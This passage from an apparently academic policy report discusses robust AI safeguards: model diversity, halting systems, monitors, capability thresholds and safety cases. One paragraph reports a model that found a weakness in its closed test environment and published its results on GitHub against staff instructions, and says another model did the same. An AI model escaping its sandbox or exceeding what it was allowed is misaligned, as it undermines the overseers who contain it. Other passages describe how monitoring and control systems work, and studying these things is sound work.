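An early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) shows how well a ranking of policies can hold up across different futures. They simulated companies that choose energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. They kept 1,611 futures that matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. They then compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Using both was the robust choice, both by Savage's rule and by the number of futures in which its regret was low. But all 1,611 futures came from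 one model, so a mistake in how it represented companies would have affected every comparison.

Agreement between models is no evidence for a ranking if they share the error that decides it. Suppose three teams build models of a banking crisis that all include losses on loans but leave out falling asset prices. Each might find that spreading loans over more banks helps most. If the real danger is that every bank holds the same assets, all three rankings could be wrong, and a fourth model of the same kind would not reveal the error. Ensembles of epidemic forecasts have the same limitation. Simulations of AI agents can share an error when they run on the same language model, or when they all assume that halting an agent does no harm.

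The choice of futures is another possible source of shared error. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of water users in the Colorado basin, warns that analysts often assume the uncertain conditions vary independently and within a certain range. Those assumptions could change which policies look most robust. In a market of AI agents, an analyst who treated shared errors and spreading falsehoods as unrelated would include too few futures with both, making the open network look better than it is.

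Agreement between models counts for more when they could easily have disagreed. A safeguard that ranked first in both De Marzo and colleagues' groups and Zhang and colleagues' society of traders would have passed a real test, because different factors mattered most in each. Analysts can also look for a plausible model that reverses the ranking. If they find one quickly, the regulator shouldn't rely on the ranking.

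### Measures that need little estimation

Some safeguards are worth adopting across such a wide range of probabilities that a regulator or company doesn't need to settle on a single estimate, though all of them have drawbacks. Most of the detailed public examples from 2026 come from OpenAI, and they address risks from its own models more than risks from interactions between companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the safeguards by stage: closed test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

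Limiting connections is the simplest measure. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and automatically stops a job if its monitors detect that a model has got online. But a model trained this way gets no practice with live websites or other companies' agents. Caps on connections between agents also block useful exchanges, which is why the capped network earns 40 less than the open one when errors are independent. Caps can also backfire. In Haldane and May's model, a failing bank was more likely to ruin its lenders when it had fewer of them.

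Using different AI models limits how many agents fail together. Suppose each of two models has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that disables every agent running on it. If all agents use one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. If half use each model and the faults are independent, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least half the agents fail rises to about 2 per cent. Splitting the agents is worthwhile if the remaining half can keep the system running. However, it requires testing two models and giving some customers the weaker one. The benefit also shrinks if the two models have the same flaws.

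A third measure is the ability to halt AI systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, the models also stop. This is safer than letting them keep running, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt safe research. For agents that balance a power grid, a sudden stop could be dangerous. Thirty-five seconds would also be too slow for automated markets, where small crashes can be over in less than a second.

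Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already shared. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. After an hour, it found a weakness in its closed environment and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same task, did the same.

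After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused staff access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the session. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It could do all this without estimating how often the model would misbehave. The replay is limited evidence, however, because it used a few situations that the company already knew about.

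Monitoring takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors, so the total is unknown. False alarms also interrupt work needlessly. OpenAI made the first version of its long-task monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce these interruptions.

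Monitoring is more useful if people agree beforehand how they will respond to what it finds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was, and Astra became the first model to require the Critical-level safeguards, based on its capabilities and not on a forecast of an attack.

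These triggers leave more room for judgement than the reservoir levels in the Colorado simulation. An internal group at OpenAI recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Jackson and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, modelled on the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines, that forbids some risks outright. A ban removes the discretion, but it also forbids any harmless uses it covers.

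A safety case combines such measures into a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases also take time to write and review, and a company can't easily argue that its agents are safe among other companies' agents that it has never tested.

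The operator of a shared market could set limits and triggers for everyone in it, as stock exchanges do when they pause trading. It would have to test them first, because in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the false headline never triggered the American trading pause for large stocks.
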